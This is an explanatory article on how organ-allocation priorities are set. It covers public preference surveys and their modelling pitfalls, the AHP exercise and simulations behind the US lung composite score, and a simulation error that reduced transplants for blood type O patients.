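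A respondent might always pick the patient who would gain at least five more years of life than the other and, if the difference is smaller, the one with dependents. A linear model could give one point for each year gained and 4.5 points for having dependents. If the survey uses whole years, this model reproduces her choice in every pair where only one patient has dependents. But it also implies that she thinks having dependents is worth four and a half years of life, even though she has never thought that.

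The mistake starts to matter when the patients differ in other ways. Say she uses waiting time only to break ties, and the model gives it 0.1 points a year. Patient A would gain five more years than patient B, but B has dependents and has waited six years longer. She chooses A because of the five extra years. The model ranks B higher, by 5.1 points to 5, because it adds B's smaller advantages together. An allocation system constantly has to rank patients whose combinations of traits no survey included, so a model that is wrong about people's reasons can eventually favor patients they would not have chosen.

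### Letting people decline to choose

Most surveys of this kind make respondents pick one of two patients. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) showed two groups the same 15 pairs of patients and let one group choose to flip a coin instead. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) later gave language models the same option.

The 62 people who could choose a coin flip did so in 30% of their answers. The more popular patient in each pair got 89% of their other votes, or 77% of all their votes if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Among the 60 people who had to choose a patient, the more popular one got 83% of the votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. That is more than the 50% expected from guessing, but less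 than the 89% among people who chose a patient when they could have flipped a coin.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested several explanations for indecision on 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The usual assumption, that people are undecided when the patients seem about equal, was the best fit for 29 of them. For 22, the best fit was that people are undecided when both patients seem to have a strong claim, and for 11, that they are undecided when the patients are very different. A neural network best predicted the answers of another 30, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided.

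Letting people choose a coin flip can change the policy that a survey seems to support. In one of the researchers' examples, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. Forced choices make this trivial difference look important, as they do with the imagined patient who would live a week longer.

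There are also reasons to force a choice. In *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) deliberately made people choose in a UK survey, because doctors with one kidney and two patients can't decline to decide. Many people in their pilot interviews had felt uncomfortable about choosing, and the researchers worried that people who did have a preference would tick a "cannot decide" box. This is a good objection to that box but a weaker one to a coin-flip option, since an allocation system can settle a tie by lot. Experts use such options too. In *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* (2022), 84% of the experts had no preference between a candidate aged 30 and one aged 45. A survey without a no-preference option would have recorded a preference about age for all of them.

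### Feedback and the choice of questions

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a made-up remark about people's values could change their answers. Participants were told, at random, that they cared a lot about either patients' life expectancy or patients' dependents, and then chose between patients with a longer life expectancy and patients with more dependents.

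In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, heard the remark, which supposedly came from an AI, and then made ten more. The remark had no detectable effect on the later choices. In the second experiment, with 322 people, the remark came before any choices. Those who heard that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who heard no remark, a difference just short of statistical significance.

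The third experiment, with 369 people, attributed some of the remarks to "expert psychologists". The experts' remark about life expectancy raised the share from 40% to 60%. The same remark from an AI raised it to 45%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Remarks about dependents had no clear effect in any of the experiments.

So the only firm evidence is for one remark from one source. But a shift of 20 percentage points is large, and a bigger sample wouldn't remove it because it moves people in the same direction. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the first experiment resisted the remark because they had already settled on a rule, but the pairs in that experiment were also simpler, which may explain the difference. Either way, it seems safer to collect people's answers before telling them anything about their values.

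The choice of questions can also cause errors. The five attributes in Boerstler and colleagues' second study allow 5.76 million different pairs, so researchers have to choose which ones to ask about. One approach, active learning, uses a person's answers so far to pick the next question, often the pair for which the person's choice is hardest to predict. This can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but those pairs are likely to be close calls, which people waver over most.

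*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared active learning with random questions, using simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions each. When patients had five attributes, the better of two active methods overtook random questions within about 20 questions, even after a respondent had switched to entirely new preferences. With ten attributes, it did no better than random questions after such a switch, and sometimes worse, because answers from before the switch still influenced its choice of questions. Random errors in the answers did little harm. But when the weights respondents gave the attributes varied from one question to the next, active learning helped only if the variation was small. It also helped little, if at all, when respondents followed if-then rules and the researchers fitted a linear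 model. Because all the respondents were simulated, the size of these problems with real people is unknown.

### Patients, professionals and the public

Health economists often study priorities with a discrete choice experiment. As in the other surveys, respondents choose between descriptions of two patients, but the researchers plan the combinations of attributes in advance so that they can separate the effect of each one. They can express the results as trade-offs. If a year of waiting adds 0.1 to a patient's estimated value and having a dependent adds 0.3, having a dependent counts as much as three years of waiting. Such figures depend partly on the range of values the survey uses for each attribute.

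Clark and colleagues used this method with 908 UK kidney patients, 113 health professionals, 41 carers and 48 donors or relatives of donors. Patients gave high priority to people who had waited a long time, had dependents or were a good tissue match. They also favoured people with moderate rather than severe diseases affecting life expectancy.

Professionals and patients from the white majority clearly favoured better tissue matches, but patients from ethnic minorities did not. The UK had reduced the importance of matching in 2006, partly because it seemed to disadvantage ethnic minorities, who are more likely to have less common tissue types and have fewer donors from their own groups. Only 7.7% of the patients who stated their ethnicity in the survey were non-white, compared with about 20% of UK kidney patients, so an average across all patients would have given too little weight to those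 with the most at stake. Recruiting more people in the same way, mainly through a kidney charity's newsletter, would not have fixed this.

Keswani and colleagues' interview study summarises earlier research finding that kidney specialists tend to prioritise medical factors and would leave social ones to policymakers, while patients in the UK and Australia consider medical factors alongside others such as age. The Israeli experts mostly agreed with the Israeli public, though their choices departed from the country's allocation policy.

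### Should responsibility for illness count?

Studies consistently find that the public wants patients who are at fault for their illness to have lower priority, according to the review *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023). But in the focus groups described in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (Oedingen et al., 2020), this subject caused more moral discomfort than any other. Some participants thought that people who had neglected their health were less deserving. Others asked how anyone could tell when a patient was truly accountable, and wanted to give everyone a second chance.

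People may favor light drinkers, as they did in Freedman and colleagues' survey, for two different reasons. They may think heavy drinkers have a weaker claim because they damaged their own health, or they may worry that heavy drinkers will damage the new organ. Interviewees gave both reasons. Both lead to the same choice in a survey, but they support different allocation rules. Someone who has given up drinking for good would lose priority under a rule based on the first reason, but not under one based on the second.

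*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out arguments for and against the backward-looking view. One argument for it draws on luck egalitarianism, a theory of justice that gives people who suffer from bad luck a stronger claim than those who suffer from their own choices. This argument requires that patients knew the risk and could have acted differently. Critics reply that addiction weakens people's control, that genes also contribute to liver disease, and that death is far too harsh a penalty for drinking. Penalties would also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. The 2023 review adds that public support for penalties doesn't make them right, and that blaming patients for addiction conflicts with their equal moral worth.

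The forward-looking view considers how likely a transplant is to fail, regardless of blame. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of their immune system and the other because they are likely to miss their medication. They argue that if the first risk can count against a patient, so can the second, because the expected loss is the same. The main objection is that this penalises people for something they haven't done, and someone who dies waiting never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong. The researchers accept this drawback but think that saving more lives can outweigh it, provided the predictions are accurate enough.

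They also surveyed 172 UK adults. Most thought liver allocation should consider whether patients were likely to take their medication (78.6%) and to drink less in future (76.5%). Far fewer wanted to use predictions about crime (24.7%) or contribution to society (21.2%), which suggests many respondents cared more about the organ's prospects than about the patient's character. But the cause of the risk still mattered to some. In a randomised comparison, 69.8% found it acceptable to give a patient lower priority because of predicted medication use, compared with 91.9% when the prediction didn't involve behaviour.

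Researchers can also remove the question before most respondents see it. People in Clark and colleagues' pilot ranked "self-inflicted" illness highly, but the final survey left it out. Doctors had advised that kidney failure rarely results from alcohol or drugs, and that patients who seemed likely to abuse their bodies or ignore medical advice wouldn't get a transplant anyway. Leaving it out may well have been sensible, but it means the results aren't evidence that UK patients are indifferent to responsibility.

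### Noise or second thoughts?

If someone chooses the patient with dependents on Monday and the one who has waited longer on Friday, researchers can average the two answers or use the later answer. Averaging makes sense if the change is noise. People's answers vary mostly when the choice is close, and someone who finds two patients about equally deserving can pick either without having changed their mind. Researchers then have no reason to prefer Friday's answer, and asking several times gives them a better estimate of what the person thinks.

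Most people have never considered who should get a kidney, so they may work out their views as they answer. One interviewee thought of a reason they had missed before when they came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life. Averaging that person's earlier and later views would dilute the later, more considered one.

*Moral Change or Noise?* offers some evidence for each side. Of the 404 participants, 196 gave fairly stable answers and relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have become clearer about what mattered to them, or they may just have grown tired. Another 55 changed their answers more often, but the weights estimated from each session stayed fairly similar, so the changes look like noise around a settled view.

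The remaining 153 were unstable in both respects. In three of four tests, models trained on one of their sessions generally became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. Noise alone wouldn't make people steadily harder to predict, so at least some of this group were probably drifting towards different priorities. That doesn't mean they were thinking harder, since they answered faster than the 55 whose weights stayed stable.

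Keswani, Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices alone don't show which changes of answer should be respected. They suggest also collecting people's reasons, and pointing out inconsistencies to those who give contradictory answers. A survey could then ask which answer they stand by and why. There is a stronger case for replacing the old answer if the person can explain the change. If they say that either patient would do, their answer can be counted as a tie. None of these studies followed people for more than about two weeks, but an allocation rule can stay in force for years.

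## How the US lung score got its weights

The US lung committee asked people directly how much more one goal should count than another. It used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for complex decisions in business and government. In most surveys about organ allocation, people instead choose between two patients, and researchers infer what mattered to them. Months of discussion and simulation followed the AHP exercise.

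Under the score that took effect in March 2023, a patient could get up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after a transplant and 15 for being biologically hard to match. Another 25 were for "patient access" (20 for being under 18 and 5 for having been a living donor), and 10 were for efficient placement, which mostly means being near the donor. Only the efficiency weight matched the one participants had given.

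### Turning comparisons into weights

Suppose someone compares three goals: treating the most urgent patients, getting the longest survival after transplant, and helping patients who are hard to match. She says that urgency is twice as important as survival and four times as important as helping hard-to-match patients, and that survival is twice as important as helping hard-to-match patients. Her answers are consistent, because 2 × 2 = 4. Weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 satisfy all three answers, and dividing each by 7 makes them add up to 1. Urgency gets 4/7 (57%), survival 2/7 (29%) and helping hard-to-match patients 1/7 (14%).

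Now suppose she decides that urgency and survival are equally important but keeps her other two answers. No set of weights can satisfy all three. One way to find a compromise is to multiply each goal's answers together, counting its comparison with itself as 1, and take the cube root:

urgency: ∛(1 × 1 × 4) = 1.59

survival: ∛(1 × 1 × 2) = 1.26

hard to match: ∛(1/4 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.50

Dividing by the total gives 47%, 38% and 15%. She called urgency and survival equal, but urgency still gets more weight because her comparisons with the third goal also affect the result.

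Saaty's own calculation gives the same weights when there are three goals, and it also measures inconsistency. It uses a number called λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers. With n goals, λ equals n if the answers fit together perfectly, and it rises as they conflict:

consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / average index for random answers

In this example λ is 3.054, so the index is 0.027. Random answers about three goals have an average index of about 0.58, which makes the ratio 0.05. Under Saaty's rule of thumb, ratios up to 0.10 are acceptable. If she had called survival twice as important as urgency, the ratio would have been 0.19, which is above the limit and would be a reason to ask her to reconsider. A low ratio only means that her answers agree with each other, and she could still have misunderstood every question in the same way.

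### Objections to the method

Critics of AHP have long objected to its scale, which runs from 1 for equal importance to 9 for extreme importance. In the lung exercise, the label "strong" covered ratings of 4 and 5, but a participant who strongly favored one goal over another might not have meant that it deserved four or five times the weight. The scale can also force people to be inconsistent. Someone who rates A as 5 times as important as B, and B as 5 times as important as C, would need to rate A as 25 times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9. Defenders reply that people should compare only goals of broadly similar importance. They add that the method has recovered measurable quantities, such as the relative areas of shapes, quite well, although value judgments can't be checked against a measurement in the same way.

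In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear raised another objection, that adding an option can reverse the order of the others. In its original form, AHP also compares the options with each other and makes their scores on each goal add up to 1. Suppose urgency and survival have equal weight, Dee is 4 times as strong a candidate as Finn on urgency, and Finn is 3 times as strong as Dee on survival. Dee scores 0.80 on urgency and 0.25 on survival, and Finn scores 0.20 and 0.75, so Dee's average is higher, at 0.525 to Finn's 0.475. Then a third patient exactly like Dee joins the list. Because the urgency scores must still add up to 1, Dee's falls to 0.44, and Finn overtakes her overall by 0.356 to 0.322.

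Saaty argued that such reversals can be reasonable when an option's value depends on how rare it is, and he offered a version of AHP with fixed scales for cases where they aren't. The lung score avoids the problem because it uses AHP only to compare goals. Each patient gets a rating from a fixed scale, so another patient's arrival can't change that rating.

The objection most relevant to the lung score is that "how much more important?" has no clear meaning unless people know how much of each goal is at stake. James Dyer pressed this point in 1990. Most people would put saving a life above saving travel, but they might answer differently if the choice were between adding one day of expected survival and avoiding a flight across the country. One reply is that people have a typical difference in mind, but it may vary from person to person, and we can't tell from the weights what each person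 assumed.

### Who took part and what they wanted

The lung exercise ran online in the summer of 2020. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reported that 196 people chose to take part. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them, while patients, relatives and donors together made up 31%. Participants spent about eight minutes on 16 comparisons.

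Only about ten of them were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was, according to figures in OPTN (2020) minutes. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., where a committee member had encouraged them to take part. Staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is a reasonable aim for a consultation, but some participants weren't sure what they were weighing. One who gave urgency the highest rating wrote, "I don't exactly understand the priority to survive the 1st year."

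Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment but believed such experiments don't work as well with patients, according to OPTN (2020) minutes. Yet Clark and colleagues had already run one with 908 UK kidney patients. A committee member reported that some patients found the AHP exercise stressful and felt they were "playing God".

Alcorn's main table counts six groups of participants equally so that hospital staff don't dominate the results. But the general public made up 5% of participants, or about ten people, so each of them counted nearly nine times as much as a member of hospital staff.

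| Attribute | Old rules, estimated from match runs | Participants, six groups counted equally | Committee, after discussion | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Hard to match | 5% (blood type only) | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 4% (favouring those 12 and over) | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | none | 11% | 4% | 5% |
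| Efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The participants' weights add up to 98%, which rounding can explain. Alcorn's table also has a column for the committee's first set of answers, which adds up to only 91%. That column lists 10% for hard-to-match patients, but the OPTN (2020) minutes give 19.7%. Using 19.7% brings the total to about 100%, so the 10% is probably a misprint.

Participants differed most from the old rules on how to weigh urgency against survival. The old lung allocation score gave urgency 67% of the combined weight and survival 33%. The general public nearly reversed this, with 36% for urgency and 64% for survival. Every group wanted survival to count for more than it did in the old score, though hospital staff stayed closest to the old balance, with 56% for urgency and 44% for survival.

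The near reversal rests on about ten people's answers, and it may also reflect a misunderstanding. The exercise asked about survival in the first year after a transplant, but several comments show people thinking about longer periods. Committee members had answered about the first year. The committee's chair said one-year survival does little to distinguish between patients because most recipients live that long. This may be why the committee's first answers gave urgency almost three times the weight of survival.

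Professionals at organ procurement organizations ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. These professionals also cared more about efficient placement than any other group did.

### Why a weight needs a range

The 81% for efficient placement under the old rules doesn't come from asking anyone. Those rules had no weights, since they sorted patients into 36 ordered categories. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, looked for the weights that would come closest to reproducing the old rankings. Economists normally use revealed preference analysis to infer what people want from what they choose. Here, the "choices" were 6,466 match runs for adult donors' lungs in 2018, which a computer had produced by following the rules. The best-fitting formula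 was roughly:

priority = 0.040 × lung allocation score − 0.007 × distance in nautical miles − 1.601 if the patient is under 12 + 1.008 if the blood type is identical to the donor's, or − 1.008 if it is only compatible

The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. The researchers compared the attributes by the number of points between the best and worst values of each one in the data. Distance ranged from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, roughly the distance from Boston to Honolulu, and that range is worth 30.9 points. The full range of the lung allocation score is worth 3.8 points, blood type 2.0 and age 1.6. Distance therefore accounts for 81% of the total.

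A shorter maximum distance gives a very different percentage, even with the same formula:

| Largest difference in distance | Share for distance | Share for the lung allocation score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nautical miles | 19% | 42% |
| 500 nautical miles | 32% | 35% |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 48% | 27% |
| 4,415 nautical miles | 81% | 10% |

In every row, 25 points on the lung allocation score make up for the same distance, 143 nautical miles. Stewart and colleagues stress that this exchange rate is an average. Under the old rules, distance made no difference between two patients in the same zone, but it outweighed everything else between patients in different zones.

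Alcorn warned in a footnote to his table that 4,415 nautical miles might be infeasible. With less extreme distances, he wrote, the weight on distance was far below 81% but still larger than any other. By the published formula, distance has the largest weight only if the range exceeds about 550 nautical miles. Otherwise, the lung allocation score counts for more. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing paper on which the network's board based its decision, repeated the 81% without the warning. Board members could easily have concluded that distance determined four-fifths of a typical ranking.

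The participants' 10% for efficiency has the opposite problem, because the exercise asked about improving placement efficiency without giving any distances. The 10% and the 81% therefore measure different things, and comparing them can't show how much the old rules differed from what people wanted.

Staff calculated that, under the old rules, being expected to die one day sooner without a transplant offset 1.2 nautical miles of distance from the donor. It offset 27 nautical miles under the participants' weights and 47 under the committee's first weights. These figures apply to distances long enough to require a flight. One committee member found these trade-offs unsettling and said that including numbers in the questions would have changed their answers.

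The range matters in the final score too. Everyone under 18 gets all 20 points for age, but few patients get close to the 25 points for urgency. Most adults on the list could expect to live 325 to 365 days of the next year without a transplant, according to OPTN (2020) minutes. Much of the urgency scale therefore separates a few very ill patients from everyone else.

The committee also chose a curved scale for urgency, so that a day counts for more when a patient has few left. Miller and Alcorn justify this on grounds of equity. A patient with four days to live loses a quarter of their remaining chance of an offer each day, while a patient with 100 days loses 1%. They treat survival after transplant as a matter of utility, so each additional day earns the same number of points. Urgency and post-transplant survival both have a weight of 25, but an extra day of life affects the score differently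 in each.

### Discussion changes the weights

Before retaking the exercise in October 2020, committee members discussed the comparisons and explained their reasons. In one informal poll, 13 of 15 favoured children over the most urgent patients. Many appealed to "fair innings", the idea that a child has had less life than a 50-year-old and so has a stronger claim to more. Others pointed out that teenagers often do badly after a lung transplant, or asked why a 17-year-old should come before a 19-year-old who was close to death.

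When members retook the exercise, some tried to give urgency and survival equal weight, and others tried to give urgency 1.5 times the weight of survival. According to OPTN (2020) minutes, urgency ended up with 2.2 times the weight. Staff explained that AHP calculates the weights from all the comparisons at once. The earlier polls suggest how the other comparisons widened the gap. Eighteen members had put hard-to-match patients ahead of survival, and none had done the reverse. Nobody had put hard-to-match patients ahead of urgency. As in the example with three goals, such answers lower survival's weight and raise urgency's, even if a member rates the two equal.

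The committee also gave efficiency just 6%, although it had spent much of the discussion on the practical problems of travel. Members worried about small hospitals that couldn't afford more flights, and one said that a transplant team from his hospital had died in a plane crash. Staff calculated that with a 6% weight, lungs would go across the country for a difference of 15 points on the old lung allocation score. One member said the committee probably didn't want that. So the method had produced weights that its users didn't recognise as their views on two of the most important trade-offs.

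### Simulations and trade-off curves

The committee then asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients to simulate four sets of weights. Two stayed close to the committee's AHP results, one keeping the old 2-to-1 ratio of urgency to survival and the other weighting them equally. The other two were deliberately extreme. One gave 40% of the weight to efficiency, and the other gave 40% to hard-to-match patients. Simulations like these are slow, and testing only a few sets of weights can miss better ones in between.

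Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reversed the process with software that starts with the desired outcomes and searches for weights to achieve them, as described in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023). It uses machine learning to approximate the simulator, so a search takes seconds. In one example, a user asks for the fewest deaths with a median transport distance of no more than 200 nautical miles and at least as many transplants for young children as before. The software finds weights that reduce simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

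Repeating the search with different limits on distance produces a trade-off curve of the fewest deaths achievable at each distance. The curve bent at an efficiency weight of about 10%. Lower weights made lungs travel farther but saved few additional lives. Raising the weight above 10% shortened journeys but led to many more deaths. Choosing 10% is still a value judgement, even though the bend makes it look like a natural choice. Someone who cared much more about the cost of flights could reasonably choose a higher weight, and could use the curve to see how many additional deaths to expect.

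A similar analysis helped set the weight for children. The committee's 31% would have put a child 5,000 nautical miles away ahead of an adult in the donor's own hospital. In the MIT analysis, children's transplant and death rates levelled off above a weight of about 15%. The committee settled on 20% rather than 15%, partly because the simulations assumed that hospitals would accept organs more readily than they sometimes do.

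MIT's results suggested that giving any weight to how hard a patient is to match might increase the differences between blood types. The committee still gave this factor 15%, split equally between blood type, height and antibodies, because it thought type O patients needed some protection. Type O patients later lost priority anyway, partly because of an error in the simulation.

One member asked whether the committee could depart from the AHP results and was told, according to OPTN (2021) minutes, that it should combine all the available evidence and not rely on any single piece.

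The weights that the committee chose to test at the end of March 2021 added up to 105%, as OPTN (2021) minutes acknowledge in a footnote. That would not have affected any ranking, because only the ratios between weights matter. But the corrected versions took the extra five points entirely from urgency and survival, which did change the ratios. These are some of the results that Miller and Alcorn report:

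| Urgency to survival | Efficiency weight | Deaths on the waiting list | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance, nautical miles | Lungs likely to travel by air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 | 81% |
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 | 79% |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 | 78% |
| 2 to 1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 | 71% |

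Far fewer patients died on the waiting list under every new version than under the old rules. The median distance lungs travelled rose, but slightly fewer had to be flown, because the new score favours patients within driving distance and sends lungs farther only when there is a good reason.

### Choosing equal weights for urgency and survival

Choosing between the 1-to-1 and 2-to-1 versions was harder. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, the 2-to-1 version had 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list. Its supporters argued that doctors can predict death without a transplant more accurately than survival after one. Coronary disease, for example, can cause complications after surgery, but the network didn't collect data on it.

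Supporters of equal weights replied that a 2 to 1 weighting mainly helped patients with a poor outlook both before and after a transplant. Equal weights would help younger patients, who tend to live longer, and were closer to what participants had asked for. In June 2021, the committee chose equal weights and a 10% weight for efficiency, according to OPTN (2021) minutes. Thirteen members voted to send the proposal to public comment, and nobody opposed it.

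Miller and Alcorn told the board that giving survival before and after transplant 25% each produced the biggest overall improvement in survival. The results in their table don't seem to support this. Equal weights reduced deaths within two years of a transplant by only 0.27 percentage points compared with a 2-to-1 weighting. That would offset the 29 additional deaths on the waiting list only if the simulation included more than 10,000 transplants, which is several years of US lung transplants. The case for equal weights depends more on survival beyond two years, which the simulation didn't measure.

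By then, the committee had also replaced the one-year survival measure that participants had weighed with a five-year forecast, which received the final 25% weight. Several participants had asked for a longer view in their comments, so the change probably brought the score closer to what they wanted. But nobody outside the committee was asked to weigh five-year survival until the public comment stage.

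### Where the committee departed from participants

The briefing paper says the community thought urgency and survival should each make up about a quarter of the score. In Alcorn's table from the exercise, they get 18% and 19%, or 37% together, compared with 50% in the final score. Participants did want the two to count about equally, but the committee decided their combined weight. The briefing paper also says participants gave children 20% and ranked them among their very highest priorities, which is hard to reconcile with giving urgency and survival a quarter each. It says they gave hard-to-match patients about 40%, more than double the 18% in the table.

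The committee had good reasons to depart from the participants' weights, such as the simulated deaths and the wish for longer-term forecasts. But attributing its decision to the community made it harder for the board to judge those reasons.

The briefing paper was more open about prior living donors, whose weight the committee cut to 5%. Participants who wanted to favour them argued that they add organs to the supply, and that so few later need a transplant that giving them priority has little effect on other patients. In October 2020, ten of the 15 committee members voting in one poll wanted to remove this priority altogether. Members noted that donating a kidney doesn't cause people to need new lungs, and asked why donation should count for more than other generous acts, such as adoption. Some prior donors had felt uncomfortable about going ahead of sicker patients. The network's ethics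 committee, however, supported priority for donors of any organ.

Miller and Alcorn defend the lower weight by saying that prior donors very rarely need lungs and that a weight of 12% would reduce the weight on something else. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because if no prior donor is on a match run, that attribute adds nothing to anyone's score. Raising its weight and shrinking all the others in proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. The weight matters only when a prior donor needs lungs, and the committee had to decide how far ahead of other patients to put that person.

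### The kidney exercise

The network repeated the exercise for kidneys in early 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reported 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs. But the share of patients fell from 31% to 10%, while the share of hospital staff rose to 65%. The general public made up 1%, or about four people. When the results were calculated with six groups counted equally, each member of the public had about 65 times the influence of a hospital professional.

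The questions were more concrete. Participants compared descriptions of patients rather than abstract goals. One patient could no longer have dialysis, another had waited 10 to 15 years, and another was a short drive from the donor hospital. A few days after the exercise opened, staff clarified that the alternative to the nearby patient was someone very far away, to whom the kidney would have to be flown. This gave participants the range that the lung exercise had lacked, though some may have answered before the change.

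The patient without access to dialysis came first overall, and the nearby patient came last. Extreme cases like these make the questions clearer, but the answers may not apply to milder ones. Someone who would put a patient who has waited 15 years ahead of a child might not do the same for a patient who has waited two years. Some descriptions also overlapped. One participant objected to comparing a child with a patient expected to get many years from a kidney, since children would generally be expected to get many years too.

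### Continuous distribution in 2026

The network had planned to move every organ to a composite score, but the programme has stalled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told the network to pause work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, in which procurement organizations bypass patients on the match run. In January 2026, HRSA was still reviewing draft proposals, including a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys. Kidneys, livers and hearts remained under the older rules.

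The lung score stayed in use, but the split of 25, 25, 15, 25 and 10 no longer applies. The network's board took emergency action to change the weights, aiming to improve placement efficiency and reduce the median distance that lungs travel, and HRSA has announced that the new weights are in effect. The simulation had predicted that the earlier split would raise the median distance from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and the committee had accepted this in exchange for fewer deaths.

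With a composite score, the board can make such a change easily by adjusting a few numbers, without rewriting the categories. Committee members saw this as an advantage in 2021. In a letter about the planned changes, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that patients had no implementation date and couldn't tell how their scores would change. It also raised concerns about how the lung committee's unanimous recommendations had been considered. The network later invited public comment until 3 July on updates to the lung policy, according to HRSA.

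## How a rating scale and a simulation error cost blood type O patients priority

The US lung score gave blood type a weight of 5 to protect type O patients, who make up about half of the waiting list and can accept lungs from the fewest donors. After the score took effect on 9 March 2023, type O patients received fewer transplants than before, while patients of every other blood type received more. The network took four months to notice and another eleven weeks to change the formula.

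### Why type O patients need type O lungs

Type A cells carry a marker called A, type B cells carry B, type AB cells carry both and type O cells carry neither. The immune system attacks any marker it doesn't recognise, so type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, with rare exceptions, mostly young children. Type O lungs have neither marker, so patients of every blood type can use them.

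Half of lung donors and half of the patients on the waiting list are type O, so type O patients would get roughly their share if all type O lungs went to them. But when a type O lung goes to a patient with another blood type, type O patients can't take a type A or B lung in its place.

The old rules limited this loss by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score deliberately dropped that preference so that a type A patient close to death could go ahead of a healthier type O patient. The blood type points were then the only part of the score that favoured patients for being type O.

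### What a weight of 5 was worth

Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how the network calculated those points. It started with the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out, x, and put it through a steep curve:

rating = (100^x − 1) / 99

For type O patients, x is 0.50. Since 100^0.50 is 10, the rating is 9/99, or about 9.1%. The weight is 5, so blood type adds 0.455 points to a score with a maximum of 100.

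| Patient's blood type | Can take lungs from | Donors ruled out | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | O | 50% | 9.10% | 0.455 |
| B | B and O | 38% | 4.88% | 0.244 |
| A | A and O | 14% | 0.91% | 0.046 |
| AB | all types | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The committee chose a steep curve to give the most points to patients who can use hardly any donors. Someone whose antibodies rule out 98% of donors gets about 4.6 of the 5 points for antibodies. The committee used the same curve for blood type, antibodies and height, so that ruling out a given share of donors earned the same points whatever the cause.

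That principle is reasonable, but blood type never rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could get more than 0.455 points for it, less than a tenth of the stated weight. Type O patients led type A patients, their main rivals for type O lungs, by only 0.41 points. According to OPTN minutes from August 2023, this gave them some priority further down a match run but made little difference at the top, where patients' scores on other attributes differ by more.

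### Why the committee thought it was enough

The policy listed the 0.455 points, so anyone could have seen how small that was. It was harder to tell whether the number was too small, because that depended on who else was waiting and how their scores compared.

The committee considered giving blood type more weight, but the registry's 2021 simulation predicted that type O patients would get transplants faster under every version of the new score. Swanner says the committee concluded that extra points might give type O patients too much priority and put other patients at a disadvantage.

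But the simulation didn't check blood types. Simulated type O patients could receive lungs from any donor, so they competed for all the lungs with a small bonus over everyone else. Real type O patients competed for only half of the lungs, against patients of every blood type. The live matching software did check blood types, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, so the error didn't lead to any offers of incompatible lungs.

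A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have revealed the error, because it would have shown type O patients receiving type A lungs. The committee later included such a table of real transplants in its plan for monitoring the corrected score.

### Four months to notice

The committee had planned to track transplants by blood type after the launch. When it met in May 2023 to review the first month, staff warned that small samples limited how far they could break down the data, and the OPTN minutes record no figures by blood type. The problem emerged in the three-month report, which the committee discussed on 13 July. OPTN minutes and Swanner give these figures:

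| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | 52 | 30 |
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

Under the new score, deaths and removals for illness had fallen by more than 40% and total transplants had risen by about 16%, but the figures by blood type showed that type O transplants had fallen. Committee members asked whether type O lungs were going to patients with other blood types, and further analysis confirmed that they were. Type O patients had been no more urgent than others when they joined the list, but they were more urgent by the time they got a transplant. Registry staff found the error in the simulation while investigating why the forecast had been wrong.

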